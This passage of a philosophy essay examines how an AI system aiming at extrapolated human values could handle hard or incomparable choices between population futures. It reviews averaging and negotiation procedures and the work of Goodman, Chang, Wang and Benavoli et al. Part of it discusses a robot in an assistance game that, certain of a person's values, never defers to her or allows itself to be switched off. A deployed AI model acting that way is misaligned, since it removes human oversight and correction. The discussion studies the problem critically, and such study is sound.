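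Views of vagueness and incomparability don't give the system an answer. On Broome's view it is unsettled which future is better, and someone who follows Raz or Chang could say that neither is. If *c* has a hidden exact value, one future probably is better, but people who can't find that value can't want that future *because* it is better, so a system that works from their wishes would still have no basis for choosing between the futures.

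### Acting where the target gives no answer

The most cautious proposal is to act only on what every precisification supports. Suppose the system changes the world's course only if the new future is better than the one we are heading for, for every value of *c*. If we are heading for D, it will steer towards A but not B, because B is better than D only if *c* is below about 5.6.

Suppose instead that we are heading for E, a future with 100 billion people at a welfare of 11. B is better than E on every value of *c*, whereas A is better than E only if *c* is above about 3.3, so the system will steer towards B. If we are already heading for A or B, it will do nothing, and by doing nothing it still selects one of the futures it could have brought about. The same values and the same rule can therefore lead to a world of 10 billion people or of 100 billion, depending on where the world was heading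 when someone switched the system on.

Keeping options open would not be neutral between A and B. A population of ten billion can grow to a hundred billion later, but a population of a hundred billion can shrink to ten billion only through mass deaths or a long decline. A system designed to preserve the choice would therefore have to keep the population small in the meantime, and everyone who lived during the wait would live in something like A. If *c* is low, waiting would lose a lot of value.

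If *c* is vague, having the system wait longer won't reveal its true value, so at some point people would have to choose a future without learning anything new. Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there is a grand unifying theory of what we should care about, and concluded that people will have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision".

The system could instead choose by a procedure, such as averaging the admissible values of *c*. If these are spread evenly from 0 to 10, the average is 5 and A wins by 750 to 700. But if they are spread evenly from 0 to 8, the average is 4 and B wins by 800 to 760. The edge of the admissible range is probably vague too, so the procedure would need a precise figure that nobody can justify.

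The system could also toss a coin. Arbital recommends this when two people want different kinds of juice, you can bring only one, and you have looked for a juice both would like and found none. The coin is fair to the two people because each has a claim to the juice. It is less clear to whom a coin toss would be fair if it decided whether 90 billion more people ever exist.

Negotiation is another possibility. Nick Bostrom has suggested treating rival moral theories like parties in a parliament, which bargain and save their influence for the questions they care about most. We could similarly assign delegates to each value of *c*. But the result of a negotiation depends on what happens if it fails, and Arbital credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing how bad that result can be. In Bostrom's original version, each party has a random chance of becoming dictator if the talks break down. Suppose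 1% of the members want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else, a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell is then slightly worse than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand control of all the resources in return for not doing harm.

Perhaps extrapolated people should choose the procedure themselves. Yudkowsky came to prefer something like this while finishing his 2004 essay, when he decided that his rules about coherence and influence might not belong in the system's starting instructions. CEV's first task was to find out what extrapolated people would want built, and those people might replace CEV altogether. People who can't say whether A is better than B could still agree to hold a vote or to treat *c* as 5.

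Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree that experiments should settle it. The comparison works for disagreements that have an answer. An experiment measures a mass the electron already has, whereas a vote on *c* would create an exact level where there was none. People also know in advance that some procedures favour A and others favour B, so choosing a procedure may be as hard for them as choosing a future.

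### Returning the choice to people

Several philosophers think that people, not machines, should resolve hard choices. Goodman (2021) argues for this partly on mathematical grounds in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*. Designers train a machine-learning system with an objective function, which turns everything good or bad about a result into one number. Any two numbers are equal or one is greater, so no such function can represent two options that are on a par. Goodman accepts Chang's view that hard choices involve parity and concludes that there are "hard limits on AI in decision making".

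He also argues from parity against attempts to learn people's values from their behavior. If Alice chooses apple pie over lemon sorbet, an observer who assumes she can rank any two desserts will infer that she likes the pie at least as much as the sorbet. But the two may be on a par for her, and she may have had no preference until she chose.

Goodman's main example is an algorithm that recommends people for a job and is supposed to treat men and women fairly. He cites a survey listing more than twenty definitions of algorithmic fairness. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three natural conditions generally can't all hold together, even approximately. One of the three is that the algorithm's probability estimates are well calibrated for each group. Goodman concludes that some definitions of fairness are on a par, and that although a system can apply one of them, only people can commit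 to it.

The proof shows only that designers have to give something up. One definition might still be better than the others for hiring, or "fair" might be vague. The mathematical argument also applies only to systems that use a single objective function. A programmer could give the system a separate function for each of several values of *c*, as in the columns of the table, and the system could then represent A as better than B for some values and worse for others. Goodman's claim that we *shouldn't* delegate these choices doesn't depend on the mathematics, so this objection doesn't affect it.

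In a workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values*, Chang (2025) treats hard choices as a reason to redesign AI. Most systems that choose between two options can recommend the first, recommend the second, or treat them as equal and toss a coin. Her "Parity Framework" adds a fourth output, which tells people that the choice is hard. It also gives the system judgements about values, whereas ordinary systems rely on substitutes that are easier to measure. Amazon's recruitment algorithm, for example, rated candidates by their similarity to people the company had already hired, and it marked down CVs that mentioned women's chess clubs. Chang wants many small systems, each for situations in which the same values matter, because she doubts that one large model can handle every situation.

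Her example is a hiring committee whose system reports that two candidates, Arun and Bing, are on a par. Arun would be more productive and Bing more creative. After discussion, the committee may commit the firm to productivity. The system then gives productivity just enough extra weight to put Arun ahead, and uses the new weight for later candidates. The committee may instead drift into hiring Arun without committing the firm to productivity. In that case the system records that Arun got the job but still treats similar pairs as hard choices.

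Chang insists that the commitment has to be real. If the committee falsely reports a commitment to productivity, the system will rank some candidates above others who are on a par with them by the committee's own values. She thinks the same error would occur if the system acted on even a perfectly accurate prediction of what the committee would commit to, because a commitment creates value only if someone actually makes it.

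This is a serious problem for CEV, which works by predicting what people would want. If Chang is right, the system could correctly predict that humanity would commit to A, but A would still be no better than B until people actually made the commitment. One could combine the two proposals, so that extrapolation rules out D and living people then choose between A and B. But CEV was supposed to protect people from their own ignorance and prejudice, and living people would bring both to the choice. Most of the people in B also couldn't take part, because they don't exist yet. A firm can commit itself to productivity, but it's much less clear that ten billion people can commit on behalf of ninety billion others who will exist only if the ten billion choose B.

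Chang accepts that her design would make AI slower and unsuitable for some tasks, and says this is as it should be where many choices are hard. She also thinks the design could still work if she is wrong about parity, because the same mathematics could be interpreted another way. One version gives each value a range of weights. But a range has exact ends, so the system would draw a sharp line between hard and easy choices, which is as difficult to justify as any other sharp line in a sorites series.

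### Can a machine tell that a choice is hard?

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, objects that Goodman and Chang say too little about how particular AI systems work. Chang wrote in 2024 that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for human input. A self-driving car can't safely do that in traffic. Wang also points out that nobody demanded that older computer programs recognise hard choices, so Chang needs to explain why AI systems should.

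Wang separates two problems. The first, the identification problem, is that current AI agents can't identify when options are incommensurable, which for Wang means that neither is better and they aren't equal. Many agents score each option on several objectives, add up the weighted scores and choose the option with the highest total. A car's planning software does this with safety, comfort and progress, using weights that engineers tune in test scenarios, and nobody claims that the weights express a defensible moral judgement. Any two totals are either equal or one is higher, so the software never classes two options as incommensurable.

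Other systems list every option that can't be improved in one respect without a loss in another. This helps rule out the remaining options. Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers in the United States, showed which were worse than some alternative in every respect, and left the choice among the rest to policymakers. But two options can both be on the list even when the choice between them is easy. As Wang remarks, preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake would both be on it, because the cake is better in one respect.

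A chatbot can tell Sartre's student that his choice is hard and explain why. Wang doesn't count this as identifying a hard choice, because the chatbot is predicting text and has no stake in France or the student's mother. This may not matter for CEV, which concerns what people would find hard, so an accurate prediction would be enough. Wang allows that a system could in principle learn to make such predictions, but doubts that this would work in practice, since data about people's choices rarely show whether they were unsure, indifferent or facing incommensurable options.

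Wang suggests building an agent from several reward models with slightly different weights. If they all rank the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If they disagree, the choice is hard. In the population example, take six models that set *c* at 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. All six rank A above D. Three rank B above A and the other three rank A above B, and replacing A with A+ doesn't change how any model ranks the pair. So the agent would correctly report that the choice between A and B is hard and that a small improvement doesn't make it easy.

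Wang describes this only as a concept and hasn't tested it. The agent would also report the same disagreement if one of the six values of *c* were correct and the designers didn't know which. Wang rejects measures of a model's uncertainty because they can't distinguish uncertainty from incommensurability, but the votes can't distinguish them either. The difference lies in why the designers chose those six values. If they put the wrong models on the panel, the agent will classify easy choices as hard or hard choices as easy.

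Wang's resolution problem would remain even if AI agents could identify hard choices. To resolve a hard choice in Wang's sense, an agent has to deliberate until it comes to prefer one option, which involves changing its own objectives. Wang thinks that no known technology lets AI agents do this as people do. An agent could instead hand the choice to a person, but people are sometimes too slow. It could also pick at random, but that may be inappropriate when the stakes are high. Random picking also weakens the link between the agent's internal states and its choice, which matters if we want to hold AI systems accountable.

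Wang acknowledges that an agent that could revise its own objectives would be harder to understand and to keep safe. A more basic objection is that a system with an extrapolated-values target is supposed to pursue what *people* would value. If it came to prefer A by changing its own objectives, its preference would not be evidence that people would value A, and would not make A any better for them. Wang does not take a position on whether anyone should build such agents, and notes that people may want to reserve some choices between values for themselves.

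### A robot that defers

An AI system has to decide when to return a choice to people, and it may decide badly if it has misunderstood their preferences. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study this in an "assistance game", where a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences but has to learn them from her choices. The robot can carry out an action at once, do nothing, or defer to her. If it defers, she can allow the action or switch the robot off.

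Developers often train AI systems on people's choices between pairs of answers, and the people usually have to pick one. Suppose Nina has to choose repeatedly between law and music in an experiment. She picks law when she gives a little more weight to security, and music when she gives more to playing the clarinet. A robot that learns from her choices and assumes she has a complete ranking will treat her reversals as mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the robot is also certain about her values, it will never defer to her, because it expects her to choose badly. Nina only looks irrational because the experiment didn't let her say that she couldn't rank the careers. For this reason, the researchers call the current alignment procedure "flawed from the start".

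Their solution is to let people report that options are incomparable, and to have the robot track several rankings for each person. If Nina is rational, no move is then better than deferring to her on all of her rankings. Nielsen and Rigotti's participants, who could answer "I don't know", gave the kind of information such a robot would need.

But this result is weaker than it may seem. If an action is better than doing nothing on one of Nina's rankings and worse on another, then neither acting nor doing nothing is better than deferring, but deferring isn't better than acting at once either. So the robot has no reason to go ahead without her and no decisive reason to ask her. Benavoli and colleagues say that in such cases the robot remains undecided and takes no action. But doing nothing is one of its three moves and has consequences like the others, and on their own account it is no better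 than acting.

Deferring to the human doesn't avoid the problem, because in their model she also chooses to do nothing unless the proposed action is better. Suppose neither A nor B is determinately better, and the robot could change the world's course from A to B. If it does nothing, we get A. If it asks her, she turns the change down and we still get A. If the world was instead heading for B and the robot could change its course to A, we get B for the same reason.
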